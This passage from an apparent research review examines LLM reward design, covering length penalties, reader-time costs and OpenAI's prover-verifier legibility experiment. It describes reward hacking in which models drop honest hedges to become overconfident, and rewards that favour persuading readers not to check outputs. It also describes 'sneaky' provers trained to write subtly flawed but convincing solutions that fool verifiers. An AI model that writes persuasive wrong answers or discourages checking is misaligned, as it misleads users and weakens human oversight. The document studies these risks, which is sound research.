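For a question about the capital of France, B is 5, the length of "Paris". "The capital of France is Paris." has 31 characters, 26 more than B, so it scores 26. "Lyon" scores 0 although it is wrong, because the benchmark deliberately measures length separately from correctness. Among the 76 models that Borisov and colleagues tested, the typical excess length varied about tenfold. They did not time readers. They rewrote or removed requests when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, which could easily happen with a refund question that has two exceptions.

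Shortening answers can also remove something the reader needs. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) reduced three models' generated text by 47.6%, using an instruction to be brief and a method that stops generation earlier. An AI judge marked 22.9% of the shortened answers as missing something the user had requested, compared with 12.6% of the originals. These rates are rough because the judge agreed only weakly with human checks and reported too many omissions. Still, a manager who has to look up a missing exception can easily lose more time than the shorter answer saved.

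A length penalty puts the correction into training by subtracting points for each word or token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the reward

reward = preference score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

They tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, and repeated the training four times with each value.

| | No penalty | With the penalty |
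|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that it stated more confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on trivia questions and more confident. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

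Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where a correction reduces one bias and training then exploits another. They note that hedging takes words and that reward models treat it as a lack of confidence. A model can therefore shorten its answer and raise its reward by leaving out hedges.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal the problem. In a simplified mathematical example, Lamparth and colleagues remove the credit for one feature and calculate what happens to the others. Take the features as length, confidence and accuracy. Let ρ_C and ρ_A be the correlations of length with confidence and accuracy in the original model's own answers, and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. Then

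- change in confidence = −ρ_C / β
- change in accuracy = −ρ_A / β.

The correction lowers accuracy if the model's longer answers tend to be more accurate (ρ_A is positive) and raises it if they tend to be less accurate. Both cases can give identical results on a fixed test set, because that set contains answers other than the model's, with different correlations.

A correction can also reduce length bias on average but reverse it among answers to the same request, which are the answers training compares. Lamparth and colleagues tested an existing method that cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. Among answers to the same request, however, the correlation became negative for all four of the newer reward models they tested, so these models would now favour short answers in training. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with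 enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another problem.

### What word count misses

Word count is a reasonable guide to how long a document takes to read from start to finish. Cekini and colleagues cite earlier research which found that length was a particularly strong predictor of a document's reading time. But word count doesn't capture how long each word takes to read, and in their own comparison the AI rewrites had fewer words but a longer predicted time per word.

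Checking time is a bigger problem than reading time for a reward that penalizes words. A manager can read "refunds without a receipt go back to the original payment card" in about three seconds but may need several minutes to confirm it. Adding "see page 7 of the refund policy" lengthens the sentence but makes it much quicker to check. The penalty lowers the reward for adding the page reference because it counts the extra words but not the checking time they save.

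Readers can also use an answer's length as a clue to its reliability. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which models tended to write more when they were uncertain, and wordy answers were often less accurate. A penalty that shortens answers without making them more accurate removes this warning sign.

### Quality minus a weight times reader cost

A reward that takes reader cost into account could have the general form

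R = Q − λC,

where Q is the quality of the output, C is the reader cost and λ is the weight given to it. With C in minutes, λ is the amount of quality that the developer would give up to save a reader one minute.

Suppose Q is an ordinary preference score and 60% of raters prefer the longer refund draft. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that draft scores ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 points more than the shorter one. It also takes two more minutes to read and check. The two drafts therefore have equal rewards when λ is about 0.2 points per minute, and the shorter draft has the higher reward when λ is larger.

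In this example, some raters may already have marked the longer draft down for being tedious, so subtracting its reading time would count part of the reading burden twice. A developer could avoid this by asking raters to judge only the content, or by choosing λ based on how well the finished outputs serve readers.

In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, the probability of a response after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(R/β), so any part of C that is the same for every response to a request cancels out. If the refund policy is so complicated that every complete answer takes at least a minute to understand, that minute doesn't change the complete answers' probabilities relative to one another. When responses have the same content, any differences in C between them are extraneous load. But a response that omits an exception also has a lower C, so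 Q has to fall by enough to outweigh that reduction, or training will favor the omission.

### Sources for the cost term

The easiest way to estimate reading time is with a model that predicts it from text, such as RoBERTa-RT, which can score millions of outputs without new readers. But a reward based on these predictions would, like a word penalty, penalize the page reference for adding text without accounting for the search time it saves.

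Training could also exploit RoBERTa-RT's mistakes. A language model trained to lower RoBERTa-RT's predictions might produce text unlike its training data, such as strings of short, common words that are hard to follow. Training would then favour the outputs for which RoBERTa-RT's predictions are least reliable.

Measured human times avoid this reliance on a fixed model of readers. Lage and colleagues took this approach before chatbots were common, in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018). They wanted decision trees, a kind of model that reaches a prediction through a series of simple questions, that people could use quickly. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a model M after seeing the data satisfies

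log p(M | data) = log p(data | M) + log p(M) + constant.

The first term on the right measures how well the model fits the data. The second, the prior, measures how much we favour the model before seeing the data. Lage and colleagues used people's average response times to set the prior. The sum then has the same form as Q − λC, with fit as the quality Q and slow responses as the penalty C.

They timed seven people on each tree for a set of census data and nine on each tree for data about mushrooms. They had hoped to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but the times collected there barely distinguished a simpler tree from a more complex one. The means were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of about three and two seconds. The medians differed in the opposite direction, at 26.9 and 30.3 seconds.

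Unlike a decision tree, which stays the same while people use it, a language model writes a new output for every request and changes throughout training. A developer would probably have to time readers on a sample of outputs and train a second model to predict the times for the rest, just as a reward model predicts preferences. Unlike RoBERTa-RT's predictions, these would include checking time, but the developer would have to keep collecting new times as the outputs changed.

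### Response time as a sign of preference

Several researchers have already used response times in reward models, but to estimate the strength of a rater's preference rather than the effort of reading. They measure how long the rater takes to choose between two answers and treat a quicker choice as a sign of a stronger preference.

*ResponseRank* (2025) bases this approach on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. The model describes a choice as a noisy build-up of evidence that stops when it reaches a threshold for one of the options. Let v be the average speed of the build-up, which is larger when the rater sees a larger difference in value, and a the distance to either threshold. With the noise scaled to 1,

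- chance of choosing the first option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))
- average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av).

The first line is the Bradley-Terry model, with 2av as the difference between the two scores. The second line adds information that the choice alone doesn't provide.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer refund draft fairly weakly (v = 1), 40% strongly prefer the shorter one (v = −3), and a = 1. The longer draft wins about 53% of the choices, but the average v is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours the shorter draft. Response times show this difference in strength, because the second group takes less than half as long to decide. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses such times to estimate the average preference of raters who disagree.

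A slow response here affects the estimated strength of the preference but does not lower the reward of both answers. An extended version of the drift-diffusion model separates the time a rater needs to process the options from the time spent deciding. Researchers remove the processing time when inferring preferences, but it is part of what they want to know when measuring reader effort. A single response time includes both, so a rater may take a minute because the answers are hard to read or because they are equally good.

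*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models predicted human preferences more accurately when given eye-tracking features, including features that another model generated from the text. If people tend to look longer at answers they like, long or repeated fixations could raise the predicted preference, whereas a penalty on reading time would always lower the answer's reward.

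The table shows what these researchers trained or selected, and how they used each signal.

| Work | Signal | Use of the signal | What the researchers trained or selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Number of tokens | Cost | A language model |
| *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* | Human response time | Cost | Decision trees |
| *ResponseRank* | Response time while choosing | Strength of preference | Reward models |
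| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Gaze | Prediction of preference | Reward models |
| Cekini and colleagues | Predicted reading time | Comparison of texts | A reading-time model |

None of these works trains a language model with a penalty for people's measured reading or checking time, and none reports that a commercial developer does so, though a developer could use such a penalty without publishing it. For now, a reward that includes this penalty is a proposal, and its likely effects have to be inferred from theory and related experiments.

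### A break-even calculation from the CSIRO study

The averages published by Irons and colleagues show how much the choice of reward could matter. Suppose a developer had to choose between supporting an AI answer with the full article, with retrieved passages or with an AI explanation, and wanted the lowest total cost to the reader. For each kind of support, let t be the time per answer, A the share of all answers that people wrongly accept, and B the share that they wrongly reject. If an accepted error costs C_A seconds and a false rejection costs C_R, then

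total cost = t + A × C_A + B × C_R.

| Per 100 answers | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 7.9 | 5.8 | 17.9 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6.4 | 11.1 | 1.3 |

If the reward counts only time, the AI explanation scores best. If it also penalizes accepted errors, but not false rejections, the explanation still scores higher than the full article as long as the penalty per accepted error is below about 205 seconds, the 3.4 minutes calculated earlier. Compared with the passages, the explanation saves only 7.6 seconds per answer and adds about 0.12 accepted errors, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below about 63 seconds. Few errors in a refund rule would take so little time to deal with.

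Counting false rejections changes the result again, because people with the explanation made hardly any. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the explanation beats the passages until the penalty reaches about 330 seconds per mistake, and it beats the full article until about 416 seconds. The next table gives the totals under several assumptions, with the lowest in bold.

| Cost of an accepted error / false rejection | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
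|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s / 0 s | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | **25.4 s** |
| 60 s / 0 s | 50.5 s | 36.5 s | **36.1 s** |
| 600 s / 60 s | 97.0 s | **74.5 s** | 133.3 s |
| 300 s / 300 s | 88.7 s | 83.7 s | **83.0 s** |
| 600 s / 600 s | **131.6 s** | 134.4 s | 140.6 s |

Each kind of support comes out best under some assumption. A developer who subtracts only time has in effect chosen the first row.

The study did not report these totals. They are calculated from its published times, which cover only correct judgments, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. If 5% were wrong and people accepted wrong answers at the same rates, the first break-even point would rise from 205 seconds to about 20 minutes, and the second from 63 seconds to about 6 minutes. People who rarely see errors would probably accept a larger share of them. The right penalty for an error therefore depends on the task, and the right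 reward depends on how often the system makes mistakes.

### Why an effort penalty rewards persuasion

A penalty on reading and checking time falls when an output is easier to check, and also when fewer readers bother to check it. Suppose an output takes r minutes to read, a share p of readers check it, and a check takes k minutes. The average time is

T = r + p × k.

If a check takes 5 minutes (k) and 60% of readers check (p), more confident wording that lowers p to 50% saves an average of half a minute per reader. To save the same amount by making the check easier, the model would have to shorten it by 50 seconds. If only 20% of readers check, lowering p by ten points still saves half a minute, but the model would have to shorten the check by two and a half minutes to match that. The fewer readers check, the less reward the model gains by making checks easier, and it gains none once nobody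 checks.

The model would have this incentive even if Q measured correctness perfectly. Making an answer's wording more convincing leaves Q unchanged and lowers C by discouraging checks, so the model gains whether the answer is right or wrong.

Discouraging checks can help readers, because some checks aren't worth making. As in Kuhle's model, a check is worthwhile only if the expected loss it prevents outweighs the effort of checking. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error takes 150 minutes to deal with. A check then saves 6 minutes on average and takes 5. A reader who skips it loses a minute on average, but the penalty counts only the 5 minutes saved. If each missed error took only 30 minutes to deal with, skipping the check would be right. A reward that leaves out missed errors would be the same in both cases.

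Replacing time with reported workload in the reward leaves the same problem. In the CSIRO study, people with AI explanations reported slightly less workload than people with retrieved passages, but were about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer. Readers who miss an error usually don't know they missed it, so they have no reason to report more frustration or worse performance.

A penalty on reading time and effort would discourage honest warnings most. A warning such as "I'm not sure the second exception still applies, so check page 4" adds a few seconds of reading and may prompt a check that takes minutes. Ordinary preference rewards may already penalize such warnings. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy in picking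 it fell by 22.6% on average. An effort penalty would therefore strengthen an existing bias against admitting uncertainty.

Nobody has shown this effect by training a language model on measured reader effort, so the evidence comes from similar rewards. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made the model more confident and less accurate. In the deadline study by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made wrong outputs easier to accept. Both results are consistent with the argument, but we can't tell from them how strong the incentive would be for a large current model.

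### Making missed errors count

The obvious remedy is to give missed errors their own term:

R = Q − λC − μE,

where E is 1 if the reader accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise, and μ is the penalty for doing so. With μ set to λ times the minutes that an error costs, persuading a reader to skip a worthwhile check would lower the reward. The difficulty is finding out when E is 1.

A developer can give readers outputs that contain known errors. Planting errors in finished text tests whether readers are paying attention, but it doesn't directly show whether the model's own mistakes are hard to notice. It would be better to train the model on questions with known answers and count how often readers accept its wrong outputs.

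Estimating the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that readers accept, takes many readings if the model is usually right. If the rate is around 50%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 96 judgments of wrong outputs. At an error rate of 5%, the developer would need about 1,900 readings to get that many. Raising the share of wrong outputs to 30% reduces this to 320, but it also gives readers more reason to be suspicious. The model could also learn to write checkable answers to the kinds of question that have answer keys and persuasive answers to the rest.

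**Accuracy-gated penalties.** A gate makes the reward for saving time depend on accuracy. For example, the reward could be 1 − λT if the reader's verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, however quickly the reader reached it.

A gate does not always protect checking. Suppose a share w of outputs is wrong and a check finds 80% of the errors. Reading takes 1 minute, checking takes another 4, and λ is 0.02 per minute. A reader who doesn't check accepts every output.

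- average reward without checking: (1 − w) × 0.98
- average reward with checking: (1 − 0.2w) × 0.90

Checking earns more only if w is above 10%. At an error rate of 5%, the gated reward is still higher for an output that nobody checks (0.931) than for one that is checked (0.891). The CSIRO times exclude wrong judgments, much as such a gate would, and the AI explanation was still the fastest. The developer would have to penalise wrong verdicts by more than the loss of the time bonus, which also requires an estimate of how much harm errors do.

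If the time penalty applies only when the output is correct, the model gains nothing directly from making wrong outputs persuasive. But if the model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones, it will probably write all of them in the style that made the correct ones quick to accept.

Rewarding correctness alone avoids much of the incentive to persuade but may leave readers unable to use the answer. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards based on the known correct answers and full sets of program tests. The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many people answered "unsure". The reward therefore also needs to favor evidence readers can use, which is the aim of training for checkability.

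**Delayed outcomes.** A developer can wait to see whether head office reverses a refund or whether code fails after release. Waiting captures the losses that matter to readers and doesn't require a test with known answers. However, the results may arrive months later, after the developer has replaced the model, and a bad outcome may be the reader's fault.

More persuasive outputs are also less likely to produce a recorded failure. If an error is so plausible that neither the manager nor head office notices it, the output earns the same reward as a correct one. Auditing a random sample of outputs would catch some of these errors, but only if the sample includes outputs that nobody complained about.

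All of these remedies need to be tested on the trained model's outputs. For corrections to reward models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend recording length, confidence and agreement with the user before and after training, with at least two different starting models. Tests of a reward based on reading time and effort should also record the false acceptance rate, the share of readers who check and the number of omitted facts. If time falls and false acceptance rises, readers may be saving time because the outputs have become more persuasive.

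### Noise, different readers, expense and privacy

Human times vary so much that a comparison of two similar outputs takes many readers. The effect sizes in the CSIRO study imply a standard deviation of about 21 seconds between people in the same group. To detect a difference of 5 seconds with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (21 / 5)² ≈ 280 people for each output.

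Training can tolerate uncertainty about individual pairs of outputs. A model that predicts reading time can learn from many outputs with only one noisy reading time for each, because random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors, such as those caused by practice, don't cancel out. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, a person who took the same quiz ten times was about two seconds faster at the end than at the start. If readers always saw outputs from the newest version of a model last, practice would make those outputs seem easier to read, so the order has to be random.

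Readers also differ in speed and knowledge. Comparing each person's times with that person's own average removes much of the difference in speed, but it doesn't account for differences in knowledge. An experienced manager may want only the rule, while a new one needs the reasons for it. A single penalty based on average time and effort would push the model towards the same compromise for both. The developer could estimate time and effort separately for each group, but would then need enough readers in each and some way to tell which group a user belongs to.

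The cost depends mainly on whose time the developer buys. At the CSIRO study's pay of $12 an hour and full-article pace of 46 seconds per judgment, one judgment costs about 15 cents and 50,000 cost about $7,600. At the $150 an hour that METR paid experienced programmers in its first trial, the same hours would cost about $95,000. Neither figure includes recruitment or audits, and checking a long report takes far more than 46 seconds. These sums are small for a large AI developer if it collects the data once, but they grow if it has to time new readers after every change to the model.

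Ordinary users would supply more realistic reading times at almost no cost, but collecting them raises privacy problems. A page timer can show an employer which managers read slowly or skip the policy. Gaze recordings require a camera and can reveal what a person looked at and what they ignored. The developer could store only a total time per output, without names, but this would make it harder to correct for each person's usual reading speed.

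People who know someone is timing them may also hurry. Measured time would then fall even though the outputs were no easier to read, and the model would earn reward for checks that readers skipped. Paid volunteers whose employer never sees the data have less reason to hurry, but they have less to lose from a wrong refund.

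## Training outputs to be easier to check: the prover-verifier experiment

A developer can also train a model to write checkable outputs by using a much smaller language model, rather than timed readers, as the checker during training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, then asked people to judge the results under a time limit. The experiment is now dated, because it used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems, which are far easier than the mathematics that current models can do. It remains useful because it tested the trained outputs on people working under a time limit, which most later studies that built on it have not done.

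### Correct answers that were hard to check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to get the right answer. A program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the known one, regardless of its working. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible.

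Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from the start of training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. The decline was largest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions produced after heavy training as on those produced after less training.

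Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason for this. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the text before it can drift arbitrarily far from ordinary language without lowering the reward. They report that users now share tools for translating models' jargon into plain English, such as one that turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

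### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that scores them the verifier. They define a prover as checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including one trained to deceive it.

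Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 to 1. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if the solution's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

- completeness: correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every x
- soundness: if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0, for every x and every prover π′ of the same kind.

For a human verifier, soundness would mean a false acceptance rate of zero, even for the most misleading outputs. No model or person achieves this, so the researchers aimed for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

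### How a round of training works

The researchers started with grade-school problems that had known answers and used ChatGPT to write more. They gave half of the problems to the verifier and half to the prover. Each round has two phases:

1. **Training the verifier.** The verifier compares solutions to the same problem and learns to give the correct one a higher score. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as a preference reward model does, but the labels come from the answer key and not from raters' choices.
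2. **Training the prover.** The researchers instruct the prover to be either helpful or "sneaky", with equal probability. In the sneaky role, it has to write a convincing solution with a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

The prover's new solutions, including wrong ones that fooled the verifier, then replace part of the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models restart from their original state each time, so only the mix of solutions in that data changes between rounds.

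The prover's reward combines the verifier's score with whether the solution's correctness fits the role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Let c be +1 if the solution is correct and −1 if it is wrong, and h be +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Then

- R = c × h × V′ if V′ is above 0
- R = −1 otherwise.

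A solution that scores above average therefore gains reward if it fits its role, meaning it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and loses reward if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, even if it fits its role. Oddly, this means that in the helpful role, a wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average gets −0.5, which is better than the −1 for a correct solution that scores below average. The researchers prioritized convincing the verifier over fitting the role because training worked better that way.

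Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the prover the verifier's score only when the solution's correctness matched the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky), and a fixed penalty otherwise. With this reward, helpful and sneaky solutions kept distinct styles throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the main reward, a small model could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last.

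### One problem, three solutions

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. OpenAI published several solutions to this problem. The working in the table comes from OpenAI's examples, but the scores are invented to show how the reward works.

| Role | Working | V′ | c × h | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
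| Helpful, round 5 | 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | +0.8 | (+1) × (+1) | +0.8 |
| Sneaky, round 1 | 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 36 | −0.4 | (−1) × (−1) | −1 |
| Sneaky, round 3 | 3 × 5 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75 | +0.6 | (−1) × (−1) | +0.6 |

The solution that ends in 36 contains a multiplication error that anyone can spot without looking back at the question. The solution that ends in 75 multiplies correctly but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so a reader has to compare the working with the question to find the mistake. In the next round, the verifier trains on solutions like the second one, labelled as wrong. If it learns to score them below average, their reward is −1 and the prover has to make a different kind of mistake.

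Errors became subtler over the rounds. GPT-4 rated each part of every sneaky solution, and the average rating rose while the rating of the worst part stayed very low. So the flaw was still there, but more of the text around it was sound.

### Results with timed readers

In the main test, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. About half of the solutions were correct. The researchers assigned solutions at random and paid the contractors for completing the work, regardless of accuracy.

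As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the last round, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from the start of training, but no easier, and the model solved many more problems. Training for correctness alone, by contrast, had made solutions much harder to judge.

The times cover only correct judgments, as in the CSIRO study, and the accuracy figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections. The researchers also excluded about a third of the problems in each round because a prover's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so the results provide little evidence about problems that the model nearly always solves.

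The paper's summary also reports that people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the data. Fatigue could explain the decline more easily than learning, which should have made people more accurate. The main test did not include sneaky solutions, so the evidence that they became harder to catch is much weaker than the evidence about helpful ones.

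In the same pilot, the researchers tested a version of the training with no roles, where the prover's reward was the verifier's score. This version is closest to ordinary RLHF. People's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but the pilot was too small and too flawed to show that the roles are necessary.

### The size of the verifier

The method worked only when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but not too small. The table gives the computing power used for the verifier's initial training as a fraction of the prover's.

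| Verifier relative to prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover became weak and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover found it harder to fool the verifier |
| Equal | The prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to follow even a clear solution, and that a verifier as large as the prover may fail because the prover can predict its mistakes more easily. They can't rule out that other training settings would have worked.

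Within the useful range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards to attack each verifier. When the verifier had 1/100 of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had 1/1,000, two of the three kinds of attack still succeeded until round 4.

### The accuracy given up

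The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". OpenAI says that checkability training kept about half of the improvement in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

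A loss of this size can cancel the benefit of easier checking. Suppose readers misjudge 28% of the correctness-only model's solutions and 15% of the checkable model's, a ratio close to OpenAI's "nearly twice as many errors". Suppose also that these rates are the same for right and wrong solutions. For 100 problems, readers would then accept and reject the following numbers of solutions.

| Per 100 problems | Correctness only | Checkable |
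|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 57.6 | 51.0 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 14.4 | 34.0 |

Readers accept slightly more errors from the checkable model because it makes twice as many, even though they catch a larger share of its errors. With these accuracies, they would accept fewer only if its false acceptance rate were less than half the other model's. They do reject far fewer of its correct solutions, which saves them from redoing correct work. The misjudgment rates are invented, so the table shows how the two effects trade off, not which model was better.

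Kirchner and colleagues note that they may have overestimated the loss, because the same text had to both solve the problem and explain the solution. Sullivan and Koller, however, prove that some loss is unavoidable, because loosening any limit a developer sets on how far a model may drift from human language allows a higher reward.

The proof does not show how large the unavoidable loss is, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. The loss could be tiny in practice. The proof also counts changes in the answers as drift, so a model that keeps its reasoning readable but becomes more certain of the right answer can count as drifting, even though its solutions are no harder to check.

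### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tested a remedy that Kirchner and colleagues had proposed. They trained one model, the solver, only for correctness. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answer. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

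The translator's reward discourages it from making the solver's mistakes look convincing. A rewrite that scores above average increases the reward if the solver was right and reduces it if the solver was wrong. But the translator isn't given this information, so it can respond to the incentive only to the extent that it can detect mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
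| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The 22.3% figure probably overstates the advantage of separating the two jobs. Kim and Lee point out that the single model could not work through the problem before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low score.

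They did not test the solutions on people, and one of their examples suggests why such a test is needed. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lent over two days, if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After training, the translator gives 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and the answer 126. The correct solution is short, but readers have to add 42 and 126 themselves to check it.

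*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) separates solving from explaining more completely by giving the explaining model the solution. The model earns reward when its explanation makes a student model more likely to produce that solution. It could do this by just repeating the answer, so a second part of the reward favours steps that make sense to the student from the question alone. This rewards explanations that teach well, but not necessarily ones that make wrong solutions easy to reject.

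Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained a single model for clarity and correctness in separate steps. They cut off its reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three other models continue from there. The original model earned a reward each time one of the others matched its answer. The researchers then trained it on correct final answers without directly training the reasoning. The table gives average changes in accuracy, calculated from their results on four reasoning tests.

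| Training | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity only | −3.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Correctness only | +2.8 points | +3.1 points |
| Both in one reward | −1.5 points | −0.9 points |
| Clarity first, then correctness | +1.8 points | +1.5 points |

Training for correctness and clarity separately lowered scores by one to one and a half points compared with training for correctness alone, while combining both goals in one reward lowered them by about four. However, the clarity reward requires only that the other models reach the same answer, so a clear argument for a wrong answer earns as much as one for a right answer. The setup also has no sneaky role to train the other models to reject clear but wrong arguments.

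### From a small model to a human reader

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to judge. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) later gave this some support in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, which found that people tended to give higher rankings to explanations that led different models to the same answer. But people can prefer an explanation without being any better at finding its mistakes, as Palod and colleagues found with one-sided arguments.

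The connection may be weaker outside mathematics. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models parts of 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 larger models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. In mathematics and logic, reasoning that helped the small models continue also tended to be easier for weak models to verify. That tendency was weaker when the reasoning depended on facts. Checking a refund draft depends on facts, because the manager has to know what the policy says.

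More accurate models also tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the small models (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for usefulness. Strong models can therefore write reasoning that weaker ones can follow, but training for correctness doesn't ensure it.

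A small verifier's low error rate applies only to the kinds of deception it was tested on. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions over up to 12 rounds of discussion with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, or 9.1% when Sonnet was told that the verifier was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance. A prover trained to fool Haiku might do much better than one that was only instructed to.

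Kirchner and colleagues' method also needs known answers to train the verifier and decide whether each solution fits its role. Head office could write an answer key for a thousand refund cases, but nobody has one for a new risk assessment or a literature review. The researchers hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write checkable solutions to other problems, but they used only one dataset and did not test this. Grade-school problems are unusually easy to check because the question contains every fact the reader needs.

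The reward did not include human time. The researchers measured how long people took only after training, so the faster judgments were a by-product. Leaving time out of the reward avoids the incentive to discourage checking that a penalty on readers' time would create. But if the verifier had given higher scores to longer solutions, the prover could have increased its reward by giving people more to read.
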